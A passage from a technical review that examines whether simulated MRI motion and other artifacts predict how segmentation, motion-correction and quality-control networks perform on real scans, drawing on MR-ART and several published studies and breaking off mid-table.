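The last two columns give the share of all test images on which the network marked nothing. On ventricle scans with the strongest smoothing, the U-Net's average Dice score was 0.04, while UNETR's was above 0.50. The clean scores give no indication of a gap this large.

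Boone and colleagues suggest that averaging partly explains UNETR's advantage. The U-Net's first layer combines 27 voxels at a time, while UNETR's combines cubes of 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096 voxels. In a plain average, noise of 10 units would shrink to 1.9 in the smaller block and 0.16 in the larger one. This explanation would not apply to ghosts, because they do not average out. Consistent with this, the advantages that Boone and colleagues emphasize are for noise, smoothing and lower resolution. UNETR's advantage under smoothing more likely comes from its use of distant anatomy.

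Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal found that the type of corruption can determine which of two networks performs better. They compared a U-Net with an Attention U-Net, which adds gates that suppress irrelevant parts of the image. On clean images, the U-Net scored 0.988 for the whole tumor and the Attention U-Net scored 0.990. At the middle severity level, the Attention U-Net did better under noise (0.486 against 0.323), but the U-Net did better under a contrast change (0.393 against 0.241).

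The low scores under noise may largely reflect false alarms on slices without a tumor. The scores cover all 400 test slices, and only about 47% of slices in the full dataset contain a tumor. On 120 slices with tumors, the Attention U-Net scored 0.911 under the same noise when the researchers averaged 30 slightly randomized runs. They credit the averaging for the improvement, but the choice of slices could explain much of it. If the network scored 0.911 on slices with a tumor and zero on the rest, it would average 0.43 overall, close to the reported 0.486.

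D'Amour and colleagues found that several kinds of model can diverge even when they share an architecture and training data. Shet and colleagues trained three nnU-Nets that differed only in their random seeds and measured how much their predictions varied at each voxel. This disagreement rose by about 23% under the strongest bias field and 31% under the strongest blur. A single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5% under the same bias field, although its confidence had become about 25% less accurate as a guide to its errors. Disagreement among a few copies of a model therefore gives a tester some warning of problems that one copy's confidence would not reveal, at least for bias fields and blur. Shet and colleagues did not test ghosting or motion, where all three networks might make the same mistake.

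## Does simulated motion predict failure on real motion?

Nearly all the tests described so far altered clean scans. A hospital wants to know how a model will do on patients who really moved. The claim that simulated motion predicts this can mean at least four things:

- The average drop in Dice score is about the same under simulated and real motion.
- The models that hold up best under simulated motion also hold up best under real motion.
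- If a model fails on a simulated version of someone's scan, it also fails when that person moves.
- The model makes the same kinds of mistakes.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose real motion lowers one model's Dice score by 0.05 and another's by 0.10, while simulated motion lowers them by 0.20 and 0.25. The simulation overstates the harm by 0.15 but still identifies the model that motion harms less, which is enough for a developer choosing between the two. It would mislead a hospital deciding whether to trust the models' outlines. A simulation could also match the average loss exactly without showing which patients' scans will be outlined badly.

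### Volunteers who nodded on cue

Testing these claims requires scans of the same people with and without movement. Much of the evidence comes from MR-ART, which Nárai, Hermann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*. They scanned 148 healthy adults aged 18 to 75, half of them younger than about 25, in one 3-tesla scanner. Each volunteer had three T1-weighted brain scans, one lying still, one with five nods and one with ten, except for eight who lack one of the nodding scans. The word "MOVE" appeared on a screen for five seconds at even intervals, and the volunteers tilted their heads down and up without lifting them from the table. Nárai and colleagues chose nodding because earlier studies had found it the most prominent kind of head movement during scans.

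The number of nods only loosely indicates severity. Kemenczky, Vakli and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts*, studied 110 volunteers from the same laboratory, and their scans overlap with MR-ART. They compared 177 nodding scans with still ones. Radiologists rated 11 of the nodding scans as good, 75 as medium and 91 as bad.

### How close the averages came

Olsson and colleagues simulated the nodding on the still scans from MR-ART in two ways. The first used TorchIO's standard function (version 0.18.73) with five or ten movements, random rotations of up to 15° about each axis and no translation. The second used a version of that function modified to match the instructions given to the volunteers. It rotated the head only in the nodding direction, spaced the nods evenly, built each nod from four successive head positions, and spread the artifacts along the real phase-encoding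 direction, from front to back.

They then outlined the cerebral cortex with six programs. FastSurfer and SynthSeg+ (a later version of SynthSeg) are neural networks, while FreeSurfer, BrainSuite, ANTs and SAMSEG use more traditional methods. They used the Dice score to compare each program's outline on a scan with motion to its outline on the still scan. The table shows how much the average score differed between simulated and real motion.

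| Simulation | 5 nods | 10 nods |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TorchIO | 0.13 too low | 0.19 too low |
| Modified TorchIO | 0.05 too high | 0.02 too high |

The standard simulation therefore greatly overestimated the harm from motion, while the modified one slightly underestimated it. These averages leave out BrainSuite, which produced no outline for most of the real nodding scans.

The comparison is not quite even, because a simulated scan comes from the same recording as the still scan and would be identical to it without the artifact. A real nodding scan is a separate recording with its own noise and a slightly different head position, and Olsson and colleagues had to align its outline with the still one. These differences lower the Dice score even if the nods do no damage. Kemenczky and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much. For structures deep in the brain, the median Dice score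 between two scans that were both rated good was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the program. If a second recording also lowers the score by 0.05 in the cortex, the modified simulation matched the effect of real motion for five nods and lowered the score by 0.03 too much for ten, while the standard simulation lowered it by 0.18 and 0.24 too much.

Some of the agreement may also come from tuning. MR-ART doesn't record how far or how fast the volunteers nodded, so Olsson and colleagues set the angle empirically to 15° and assumed that a nod takes 2.5 seconds. If they chose the angle by comparing images, a close match at one number of nods is partly fitted rather than predicted. The step from five nods to ten is a better test because only the number of nods changed. Over that step, the Dice score fell by 0.03 more with simulated motion than with real motion.

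### Why random movements did too much damage

The modified version changed the axis of rotation, the timing and the direction of the artifacts at once, so the study can't separate their effects, though simple arithmetic suggests that the timing was responsible.

 

In the modified simulation, the head is out of place for 4% of the 316-second scan with five nods (12.5 seconds) and 8% with ten (25 seconds). The standard function instead leaves the head in each new position until the next movement. Five movements divide k-space into six segments, only one of which comes from the unmoved head, so on average 83% of the lines come from a displaced head. With ten movements, the average is 91%.

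The standard function's randomness is still useful for adding variety to training data, as Olsson and colleagues point out. Its default of two movements also leaves a much wider band at the center of k-space intact, so the loss could be smaller. The overstatement of 0.13 to 0.19 applies to these settings and this pattern of movement, and is not a general correction factor for TorchIO.

Measuring image quality alone would not have revealed the whole problem. With the standard function, image quality did not get steadily worse between five movements and ten, but the simulated Dice score must have dropped by more than 0.06, because its gap to the real score widened by that much even as the real score fell.

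### Predicting individual scans

To compare individual scans, Olsson and colleagues used three measures of image quality. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) fall as quality gets worse. The coefficient of joint variation (CJV) rises, because it divides the spread of brightness within white and gray matter by the difference between them:

CJV = (σ_white + σ_gray) / |μ_white − μ_gray|

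If white matter averages 100 and gray matter 80, each with a standard deviation of 8, the CJV is 0.8. For each measure, the table gives the average difference between simulated and real scans and r², the share of the variation between real scans that the simulated scans account for.

| Measure | Difference, standard | Difference, modified | r², standard | r², modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJV | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
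| CNR | −0.29 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| SNR | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

With an r² of 0.23, predicting each real scan's quality from its simulated version would reduce the typical error by only about 12% compared with always guessing the average. The calculation also pools the scans with five and ten nods, so some of the r² could arise just because the simulated scans get worse with more nods. For SNR, the modified version was further off on average but better at predicting differences between scans, so a simulation that matches the average well doesn't necessarily predict individual scans well.

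The weak agreement is not surprising, since the modified simulation gave everyone the same 15° nods at the same times. The volunteers each nodded differently, and the quality of their scans varied much more. For some of them, five nods produced worse artifacts than ten.

Timing could explain some of these reversals. This type of scan collects k-space in about 137 bursts, 2.3 seconds apart, so a 2.5-second nod corrupts roughly one burst. If the cues divided the scan into equal intervals, the third of five nods fell at the midpoint. A scanner that fills k-space from edge to edge measures the center at that moment. With ten nods, the closest would have been about 14 seconds, or six bursts, from the midpoint. In a five-nod scan, a volunteer who reacted two seconds late could have left the central burst intact.

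Predicting individual scans would therefore require a record of each person's movement accurate to about a second, for example from a tracking camera. Repeat scans would also help, by showing how well one real scan predicts another. No volunteer in MR-ART did the same nodding scan twice, so the r² that a perfect simulation of the instructions would reach is unknown.

These correlations are all for image quality. Olsson and colleagues do not report one for Dice scores, so their study does not show whether a segmentation program that fails on a person's scan with simulated motion also fails on that person's scan with real motion.

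### One winner is not a ranking

SynthSeg+ lost the least accuracy under real motion and both simulations. The correlation between its Dice score and the number of nods was −0.37, compared with −0.51 to −0.54 for FastSurfer, ANTs and SAMSEG, −0.79 for FreeSurfer and −0.85 for BrainSuite.

Agreement on the best program is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random guess would pick the best of six one time in six. Olsson and colleagues give no rank correlation between the real and simulated losses, and with so few programs it would have to be very high to be statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, five programs would have to be in an identical order, and six would need a correlation of at least 0.89. A convincing test needs more models, preferably ones with similar scores on clean scans, since developers struggle to choose between those.

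The way the study scored the programs may also have helped SynthSeg+. Olsson and colleagues noticed that it draws a thicker, smoother cortex than the others, which can raise the Dice score without making the outline more stable. If motion shifts a band of thickness t sideways by a distance d, the Dice score between the old and new bands is

Dice = 1 − d/t

A shift of 0.5 mm gives a score of 0.80 for a band 2.5 mm thick and 0.86 for one 3.5 mm thick. Each program is scored against its own outline of the still scan, so it isn't penalized for drawing the cortex too thick. Drawing it thicker gives the same advantage on real and simulated motion, so the two tests could agree on the winner because they share a scoring method. However, SynthSeg+ agreed with FreeSurfer on the still scans about as well as most of the other programs did.

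Crashes also complicate the ranking. BrainSuite produced no outline for most real nodding scans, and FreeSurfer failed on five of the bad scans in Kemenczky and colleagues' study. Leaving these scans out raises a program's average, so a stress test should report how many scans each program failed on under each kind of motion.

### Rankings from real motion also disagree

Kemenczky and colleagues used only real motion. They compared FreeSurfer with the neural networks FastSurferCNN (the segmentation part of FastSurfer), Kwyk and their own ReSeg. The reference was again each program's own outline on the person's still scan. The table shows the median Dice scores for structures below the cortex, grouped by radiologists' ratings of the nodding scan.

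| Program | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSurfer | 0.92 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.88 |
| Kwyk | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| FastSurferCNN | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ReSeg | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

(FreeSurfer has a range because the study used two different brain atlases.)

All three networks were significantly more consistent than FreeSurfer at every level. Most of this advantage was already there when both scans were good, so it seems to come from greater consistency in general. Between good and bad scans, FreeSurfer's consistency fell by 0.04 and the networks' fell by 0.03 to 0.04. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Kemenczky and colleagues' conclusion that the networks may be less susceptible to motion artifacts. The figures for good scans come from only 11 pairs, however.

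For the cortex, FastSurferCNN was again significantly more consistent than FreeSurfer. Olsson and colleagues looked for this advantage in their own results but found little, even though the two studies used overlapping scans. One possible reason is that Kemenczky and colleagues scored many small regions of the cortex and averaged the results, while Olsson and colleagues scored the cortex as a whole. Confusing two neighboring regions lowers only the regional score. The studies also grouped the scans differently, one by radiologists' ratings and the other by the number of nods.

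If two studies of real motion can rank the same programs differently, no simulation can match both. Anyone claiming that simulated motion ranks models correctly needs to specify the structure, the score and the kind of movement.

### Too harsh for segmentation, too easy for correction

Research on motion correction has compared real and simulated tests more directly. Wang, Klug and colleagues built the PMoC3D dataset from scans of eight volunteers and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The volunteers turned, nodded or shook their heads, or moved their chins toward their chests, up to three times in a scan of 2 minutes 40 seconds. As described earlier, simulated tests made correction look more effective than it is.

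The standard TorchIO test had the opposite error, in which simulated motion made segmentation programs look worse than they were. The two errors can both occur because the tasks differ. A segmentation program only has to cope with the artifact's appearance, so an overly strong artifact lowers its score. A correction method tries to undo the movement, which is easier when every k-space line follows the rigid motion that the method assumes. Even a severe simulated artifact can therefore be easy to remove, whereas real motion also changes the coils' signals and the magnetic field.

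In *Res-MoCoDiff*, Safari, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model for motion correction on simulated motion and on MR-ART. Their results show how much the choice of score matters.

| Scans | PSNR before and after | SSIM before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy simulated motion | 28.1 → 34.2 dB | 0.74 → 0.96 |
| MR-ART, 5 nods | 28.6 → 30.4 dB | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| MR-ART, 10 nods | 27.5 → 29.6 dB | 0.72 → 0.91 |

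Correction improved PSNR about three times as much on simulated motion as on real motion, but the SSIM gains were similar. Some of the PSNR gap arises because the nodding and still scans were recorded separately, so even a perfectly corrected nodding scan would differ from the still one in noise and alignment. The model also invented anatomical details in some of the badly degraded real scans. Safari, Wang and colleagues report real-motion scores only for their own method, so readers cannot tell from these results whether the competing methods would rank in the same order on real motion.

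### Three ways to judge a correction

Wang, Klug and colleagues compared three kinds of evaluation: real motion with a still scan as the reference, simulated motion, and real motion scored without a reference. They checked the scores for real motion against human judgment. One person looked at pairs of corrected scans and picked the one with more artifacts, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a severity score for each scan. In this model, the probability that scan A looks worse than scan B is

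P(A worse than B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are their severity scores. A difference of 1 means that A looks worse 73% of the time.

With a still scan as the reference, the best automatic metric was MoMRISim, a neural network that measures how similar two scans are. For moderate and severe motion, its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.95, while PSNR agreed with them only moderately. The AI model GPT-4o rated the artifacts from 0 to 3 without a reference. Its ratings agreed poorly with the human scores, partly because it gave good ratings to overly smooth images that had lost anatomical detail.

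When motion is mild, a real still scan can be a poor reference for judging motion correction. In one example, the still scan had faint ringing that the corrected scan lacked, so scoring the corrected scan against it would have penalized the better image. Wang, Klug and colleagues suggest that simulated motion, where the true image is known, may be more meaningful in such cases.

MoMRISim itself learned from simulated motion. Each training example had a clean scan and two copies with different amounts of simulated movement, and MoMRISim learned to rate the copy with less movement as closer to the original. This carried over to real scans, which suggests that simulations reproduce the order of artifact severity fairly well, even when they don't accurately show how much harm the artifacts do or how easy they are to remove.

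### Rankings that change with severity

Wang, Klug and colleagues consider simulated motion useful for comparing methods, but they do not report whether their three correction methods ranked the same on real and simulated scans. Results in *MotionDPS* (Ortiz-Gonzalez, Kobler and colleagues, 2026) show why this needs checking. The paper tests the same three methods and its own on simulated motion, with a sampling pattern designed to resemble PMoC3D's. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels at about fivefold acceleration.

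| Method | Mild (5°, 3 mm) | Moderate (10°, 6 mm) | Severe (15°, 9 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating optimization | 32.8 | 30.5 | 21.4 |
| MotionTTT | 32.6 | 31.1 | 22.4 |
| Stacked U-Nets | 29.0 | 27.2 | 25.9 |
| MotionDPS | 31.3 | 31.1 | 28.1 |

The stacked U-Nets came last under mild and moderate motion but second under severe motion. Alternating optimization came first under mild motion but last under severe motion. The stacked U-Nets clean up the finished image, whereas alternating optimization and MotionTTT first estimate how the head moved. The rankings probably changed because these estimates become inaccurate when the movement is large.

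There is therefore no single simulated ranking to compare with the real one. A developer who tests at 15° could choose a different method from one who tests at 5°, and the right choice depends on how severe the motion is in real patients. Wang, Klug and colleagues show a PMoC3D scan with mild motion in which the stacked U-Nets lost more detail than the other two methods. This matches the simulated order for mild motion, but it is only one scan.

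### Errors that lean one way

The Dice score does not show whether an outline is too large or too small. An outline of the cortex that is too thin everywhere and one that strays randomly to either side can both score 0.85. In a study of hundreds of people, the random errors would mostly cancel out, but the thin outlines would make every brain appear to have lost tissue.

Moqadam, Dadar and Zeighami (2024), in *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions*, found this kind of error in MR-ART. They trained a model to estimate age from brain scans, using 281 adults aged 18 to 50 from another study, and applied it to 121 of the MR-ART volunteers. The table shows how much older the model estimated the volunteers to be when they nodded than when they lay still.

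| Input to the model | 5 nods | 10 nods |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-matter density | 0.95 years | 2.35 years |
| Cortical thickness | 2.28 years | 3.46 years |

Motion blurs the border between gray and white matter and lowers estimates of gray-matter volume and cortical thickness. Aging lowers them too, so motion makes the model overestimate age. The error is as large as some effects of disease. Moqadam and colleagues cite a study of 2,803 people in which the brains of people with schizophrenia looked 3.55 years older than expected. If patients move more than healthy controls, motion could produce part of such a difference.

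The true effect of the nods may be larger, because Moqadam and colleagues excluded volunteers if any of their scans failed the quality checks. Training on scans with motion did not remove the bias. A model trained on the ten-nod scans rated them 0.79 years older than the still scans.

Moqadam and colleagues did not simulate motion, so their results do not show whether simulated nods would make a brain look older by the same amount as real ones. An easy test would be to run the same model on the still scans and on copies with simulated nods added. A segmentation test could map where a program adds or misses tissue under real and simulated motion, then compare the maps.

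The evidence so far concerns how the images look. Olsson and colleagues saw distinct ringing near the cortex in the real nodding scans. Their modified simulation reproduced it well, while the standard one produced more general blurring. Ringing and blurring could shift the apparent border of the cortex in different ways, so two simulations with the same average Dice score might still bias measured cortical thickness differently. In *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss Driven Deep Learning Framework* (2026), a correction network trained on real clinical motion did better on hospital scans than one trained on simulated motion, so simulations may also miss some features of patients' scans.

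### From nodding volunteers to patients

*DIMA* (2025), a paper on motion correction, points out that the deliberate, prompted movements in MR-ART differ from the unintentional and often irregular movements of patients in hospitals. The MR-ART volunteers nodded briefly and tried to return to their starting position. A patient may instead slide slowly down the table or settle into a new position. If the head stays in a new position for the second half of the scan, half of k-space comes from that position. This is closer to what TorchIO's standard function simulates than to what the modified one does. The modified function, which matched MR-ART better, could therefore match some patients worse.

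The size of the movements also differs. By the formula Bricout and colleagues use, a 15° nod moves a typical point in the head by about 14 mm. Moqadam and colleagues cite movements of 1 to 2 mm in stroke patients and 3 mm or more in some people with Alzheimer's disease. The patient figures come from functional MRI and use a different measure of movement, but they suggest that many patients make smaller, more frequent movements.

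MR-ART contains only T1-weighted scans of healthy brains, so it can't be used to confirm the large losses that simulated motion caused in the brain tumor tests, where FLAIR mattered most. A newer dataset from Skak Madsen, Ruschke and colleagues (2026), *Brain MRI Dataset Featuring a Full Clinical Protocol With and Without Intentional Motion*, allows tests on other sequences, but its motion is also deliberate.

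Hospitals may already have better test data in the scans they repeat. In Andre and colleagues' survey, staff repeated at least one sequence in about a fifth of exams. When they repeat a sequence because the patient moved, they get a spoiled scan and a usable one of the same patient, with the same lesions, minutes apart. A hospital that keeps both can simulate motion on the usable scan and compare how much a model's performance drops on the simulated and spoiled versions. This would show how the model responds to the movements of real patients, although the pairs would overrepresent severe motion, because staff rarely repeat a scan that is only slightly blurred. Some of the repeats would also contain motion.

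## Do models trained on simulated artifacts work on real ones?

Some researchers train a model on simulated artifacts and then test it on scans with real ones. If the training helps, the simulated and real artifacts must share some features that affect the model's performance.

This evidence is indirect, because simulated and real artifacts could still cause very different numbers of failures. Suppose that real ghosts lower a model's Dice score by 0.05 and simulated ones lower it by 0.20. Training on the simulated ghosts could teach the model to ignore faint copies of the anatomy, which would remove most of the drop on real scans. But a stress test with the same simulated ghosts would have overstated that drop fourfold.

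Training on simulated artifacts can also help for reasons unrelated to how realistic they are. In the ROOD-MRI experiments, adding plain noise to the training scans made one network more robust to simulated motion and ghosting. A convincing study must therefore compare a model trained on simulated artifacts with one trained on ordinary variations, such as noise and contrast changes.

### Leg bones in volunteers who moved

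Westfechtel and colleagues made this comparison with a model that outlines the leg bones. They trained nnU-Net on scans of the hips, knees and ankles of 74 patients, and used another 19 patients to choose the final version of each model. The three models differed only in their augmentation:

- The first had none.
- The second had nnU-Net's standard augmentation, which includes rotation, scaling, mirror flips, noise, lower resolution, and changes in brightness and contrast.
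- The third had the standard augmentation plus TorchIO's motion, ghosting, blur, brightness variation and spikes. Each of these had a 50% chance of appearing, except for spikes, which had a 2% chance.

For the test, they scanned 20 healthy volunteers five times each. The volunteers lay still for one scan. During two scans they flexed their feet up and down in time with their breathing, once quickly and once slowly, and during the other two they tensed their buttock muscles, alternating sides. Dividing the scans by leg and joint gave 600 image stacks. Two radiologists graded the artifacts in each as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

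The table shows the average Dice scores on still scans and on scans with severe artifacts. It omits the third model's scores on still scans because they were the same as the second model's.

| Part of the bone | Still, none | Still, standard | Severe, none | Severe, standard | Severe, TorchIO added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper femur | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Lower femur | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
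| Upper tibia | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lower tibia | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Lower fibula | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The model without augmentation did badly on most bones even when the volunteers lay still. The training patients were 13 years old on average and the volunteers 23, and the two groups were imaged on different scanner models. Much of the benefit of standard augmentation therefore probably comes from making the model work on older bodies and a different scanner. The upper femur gives the fairest comparison, because all three models outlined it well on still scans. Severe artifacts lowered the three models' scores on that bone by 0.34, 0.24 and 0.17.

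The TorchIO artifacts made a visible difference only at the upper femur and, to a lesser extent, the lower tibia, and neither difference was statistically significant. The difference at the upper femur was 0.07 (p = 0.18), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could range from slight harm to a large gain. With mild and moderate artifacts, the second and third models' scores never differed by more than 0.01. Across all scans and bones, the gain over no augmentation, estimated with a statistical model, was 0.281 for the standard version and 0.287 with TorchIO added.

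Part of the remaining loss may come from the reference outlines, which a medical student drew on the still scans. The leg may have been in a slightly different position in the scans with motion. Westfechtel and colleagues realigned the affected foot scans but describe no such step for the hips and knees. At the lower femur, the standard model's score fell from 0.97 on still scans to 0.87 with mild artifacts, but only to 0.85 with severe ones. A large drop followed by almost no further loss suggests a displaced leg more than a worsening artifact, and augmentation could not prevent a loss caused by displacement.

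The radiologists also rated how similar the simulated artifacts were to real ones, from 1 (no similarity) to 5. The average rating was 3.6 to 3.8 within a slice, depending on severity, but only 2.6 to 3.1 across slices. The real artifacts changed in position and strength from one slice to the next, while the simulated ones were the same in every slice. TorchIO moves the whole scan as a rigid block, whereas a flexing foot or a tense muscle moves some tissue much more than the rest.

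### Small differences in overlap, large ones in angle

Westfechtel and colleagues used the outlines to measure torsion, the twist between the two ends of a bone, which surgeons need to know when they treat some hip and knee problems. The software finds landmarks on each outline, draws a line through them at each end of the bone and calculates the angle between the lines. To compare the results with the radiologists' measurements, they used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none.

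For the femur under severe artifacts, the results were:

| Augmentation | Average error | Intraclass correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6° | −0.10 | −0.61 to 0.47 |
| Standard | 7.0° | 0.38 | −0.17 to 0.76 |
| TorchIO added | 5.7° | 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.95 |

An increase from 0.38 to 0.86 is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that MRI-specific augmentation offers "minimal additional benefit", but the average error fell by only 1.3°, so a few very bad measurements may account for most of the increase. The standard model's errors had a standard deviation of 13.0°. For comparison, 26 errors of 4.5° and one of 73° would give an average of 7.0° and a standard deviation of 12.9°. One misplaced landmark can cause an error that large while barely affecting the Dice score.

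The confidence intervals also overlap, and the 0.86 needs some caution. In the right leg, the third model's angles under severe artifacts had a standard deviation of 16°, about twice that of the radiologists' angles. Single measurements with such different spreads cannot reach an agreement of 0.86, so the calculation must have averaged or pooled the measurements.

The study's significance test showed no difference between the average angles from the two augmented models, but a model can get the average right while being badly wrong about individual patients. The benefit does seem minimal for the outlines as a whole. Whether TorchIO's artifacts prevent rare, large errors in angle remains open, and 27 severe femur scans were hardly enough to settle it. The number of failed measurements is also inconclusive. Under severe artifacts, the standard model gave no angle for one of 27 femurs and four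 of 32 tibias, while the third model gave none for two tibias and measured every femur.

Westfechtel and colleagues recommend standard augmentation for most uses. They add that a technologist would often notice artifacts this severe and repeat the scan, which limits the value of improving a model's performance on them.

### Detectors trained without real motion

Networks that detect motion test simulation more directly than segmentation models do. A segmentation model can do well on a blurred scan because it has learned the usual shape of a femur, but a detector has to identify the artifact itself. Researchers train the detector on simulated motion and test it on the few graded real scans they have.

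In *AI-based motion artifact severity estimation in undersampled MRI* (2024), Beljaards, Pezzotti and colleagues trained a network to detect motion in scans with up to eightfold undersampling, where aliasing can resemble motion. They simulated the motion on raw multi-coil data, using 393 head movements that a camera system had recorded while people nodded or shook their heads. The network learned to estimate the average difference in brightness between the image with simulated motion and the same image without it.

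They tested the network on 84 MR-ART scans of 28 people. For comparison, they trained a second network on real MR-ART scans and the radiologists' grades.

| Task | Trained on simulated motion | Trained on real motion |
|---|---|---|
| Still or nodding | 91% | 96% |
| Good, or medium and bad | 88% | 95% |
| Good, medium or bad | 76% | 85% |

The difference in the first row is eight errors versus three. The first network had distinguished still from moving heads with 93% accuracy on simulated scans, so its accuracy fell little on real ones. Undersampling also did little harm, since a version trained and tested on full scans was 92% accurate.

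Two features of the study made the task easier. The training set included MR-ART scans from 120 other volunteers or sessions, with simulated motion added, so the network had already been trained on images from this scanner. Beljaards and colleagues also used 120 real MR-ART scans to choose the thresholds that turn the network's estimates into grades.

The network did worst on scans that the radiologists had graded medium. It got only 48% of these right, calling 30% good and 22% bad. Even the network trained on real grades got only 57% right, so the errors are partly due to the vague boundary between grades. When two slices from the same volunteer had different grades, the network gave the worse one a higher estimate 98% of the time, but between people it sometimes gave the better scan the higher estimate.

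Beljaards and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct fourfold-undersampled scans with simulated motion. On scans with real motion, its images scored higher than those from a network trained only on still scans, with an average SSIM of 0.81 against 0.75. On still scans, it scored slightly lower, 0.887 against 0.892.

### Fifteen datasets without known movement

Bricout and colleagues trained their motion estimator only on TorchIO's simulated motion, using scans from a different collection than MR-ART. Testing it against the MR-ART grades is therefore a stricter test of transfer. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those grades, though a correlation can't be compared directly with an accuracy.

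Most collections of scans have no grades for motion, so to test the estimator on more of them, Bricout and colleagues used the fact that motion makes the cortex look thinner. They ran it on 15 real datasets, including MR-ART. In 12 of them, scans with higher motion estimates had a thinner cortex after allowing for age and sex. The other three contained 62, 93 and 49 scans, and it's unclear whether the estimator failed on them or the people scanned hardly moved.

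This check is weaker than a comparison with known motion. Anything that blurs the border between gray and white matter could raise the motion estimate and lower the measured thickness, even if the person lay still.

The measured cortex became 0.15 mm thinner for each millimeter of simulated movement, and a similar 0.12 mm thinner for each millimeter of estimated movement in MR-ART. But across the 12 datasets, the thinning per millimeter ranged from 0.08 to 0.90 mm. The two largest values came from high-quality collections whose participants moved little, where a small error in the estimated movement has a large effect on this figure. The estimator seems to rank scans reasonably well, but a millimeter on its scale may not represent the same amount of movement in every dataset.

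In an earlier study by the same group, transfer worked much less well. Bricout, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Quality Control of MRI Images Using Synthetic Motion Data*, first trained a network to estimate simulated motion. They then froze it and trained a small classifier on its output to predict general quality grades for real scans. There were three grades, with "poor" and "fair" combined into one. They used 115 scans for training and 224 from the same seven hospitals and research centers for testing.

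The pretrained network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the three grades, was 0.41. A network trained from scratch on the real scans reached 0.35, and guessing would give 0.33. The gain of 0.06 is unreliable because only nine test scans were poor or fair, and getting one more of them right would raise the balanced accuracy by 0.04. The grades also covered faults other than motion, which the first stage of training had not prepared the network to judge.

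### From research scans to hospital scans

The archive of a busy hospital differs from MR-ART and most other research collections. The hospital trust of Greater Paris has a data warehouse with more than 200,000 T1-weighted brain scans from 39 hospitals, and motion affects about 28% of a large sample of them. In *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024) first trained networks to detect motion, noise and poor contrast simulated on good research scans. They then retrained the last three layers of each network on 3,660 hospital scans that two people had graded by hand, and tested the networks on another 385.

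The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faulty scans that a network flags and the percentage of unaffected scans that it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

| Fault | Simulated scans | Hospital scans, trained only on real faults | Hospital scans, both stages | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe motion | 100 | 74 | 82 | 86 |
| Moderate motion | 100 | 58 | 64 | 73 |
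| Severe noise | 98 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| Moderate noise | 87 | 85 | 88 | 87 |
| Severely poor contrast | 98 | 85 | 91 | 88 |
| Moderately poor contrast | 90 | 68 | 74 | 85 |

(Few hospital scans had severe noise, so on those scans the "severe" test separated any noise from none.)

Training on simulated motion raised accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points for severe motion and 6 for moderate motion, even though the networks also trained on thousands of real examples. But accuracy for moderate motion fell from 99.5% on simulated scans to 64% on hospital scans, despite the extra training on real scans. Disagreement about the grades seems to account for part of the fall, since the human raters' agreement with the final consensus grade was 73%.

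Simulated motion that was too strong may explain more of the gap between results on simulated and real scans. Loizillon and colleagues measured noise and contrast in hospital scans and adjusted their simulations to match. They found no reliable way to measure motion without a motion-free scan of the same person, so they reused settings from earlier work, with rotations of 2–4° and shifts of 2–4 mm for moderate motion. If these ranges apply to each axis, a typical point in the head moves about 7 mm, according to the formula for RMS deviation. Many patients probably move less, in which case the simulated task would have been too easy and the training data would have contained few of the faint artifacts that people grade as moderate.

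A companion paper on motion, *Automatic motion artefact detection in brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues, 2024), reports that networks trained only on simulated motion detected every case of real motion in a set of research scans. However, all the scans in that set had motion, so a network that flagged every scan would have achieved the same result. The paper concludes that networks trained on research scans need further training on hospital scans before they can work on those.

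### Could the network be recognizing the software?

A network that scores near-perfectly on simulated scans may have learned to detect traces that simulation leaves but a scanner does not, instead of the effects of motion. When TorchIO rotates a scan, for example, the interpolation also averages the noise of neighboring voxels. A new voxel midway between old ones on all three axes is the mean of eight, so its noise is 1/√8, or 35%, as strong. The parts of k-space that come from moved copies therefore contain less noise than the part from the original scan. A network that detected this mismatch could score close to 100% on simulated motion but be useless on real scans.

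Real scans lack this signature, so recognizing it can't explain the 91% accuracy of Beljaards and colleagues' detector or the rank correlation of 0.71 that Bricout and colleagues report. Both networks must have learned something that real and simulated motion have in common. But a network can learn the signature as well as these shared features, and its score on simulated scans doesn't show how much it relies on each.

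Bricout and colleagues gave the clearest evidence that this matters. They trained four versions of their estimator on the same simulated motion. The table shows how well each version predicted the amount of simulated movement (R², where 1 is perfect) and how well its estimates agreed with the radiologists' grades on MR-ART.

| Version | R², simulated motion | Rank correlation, real motion |
|---|---|---|
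| Smaller network, no further augmentation | 0.917 | −0.10 |
| Larger network, no further augmentation | 0.940 | 0.11 |
| Larger network, with flips, noise and blur | 0.921 | 0.66 |
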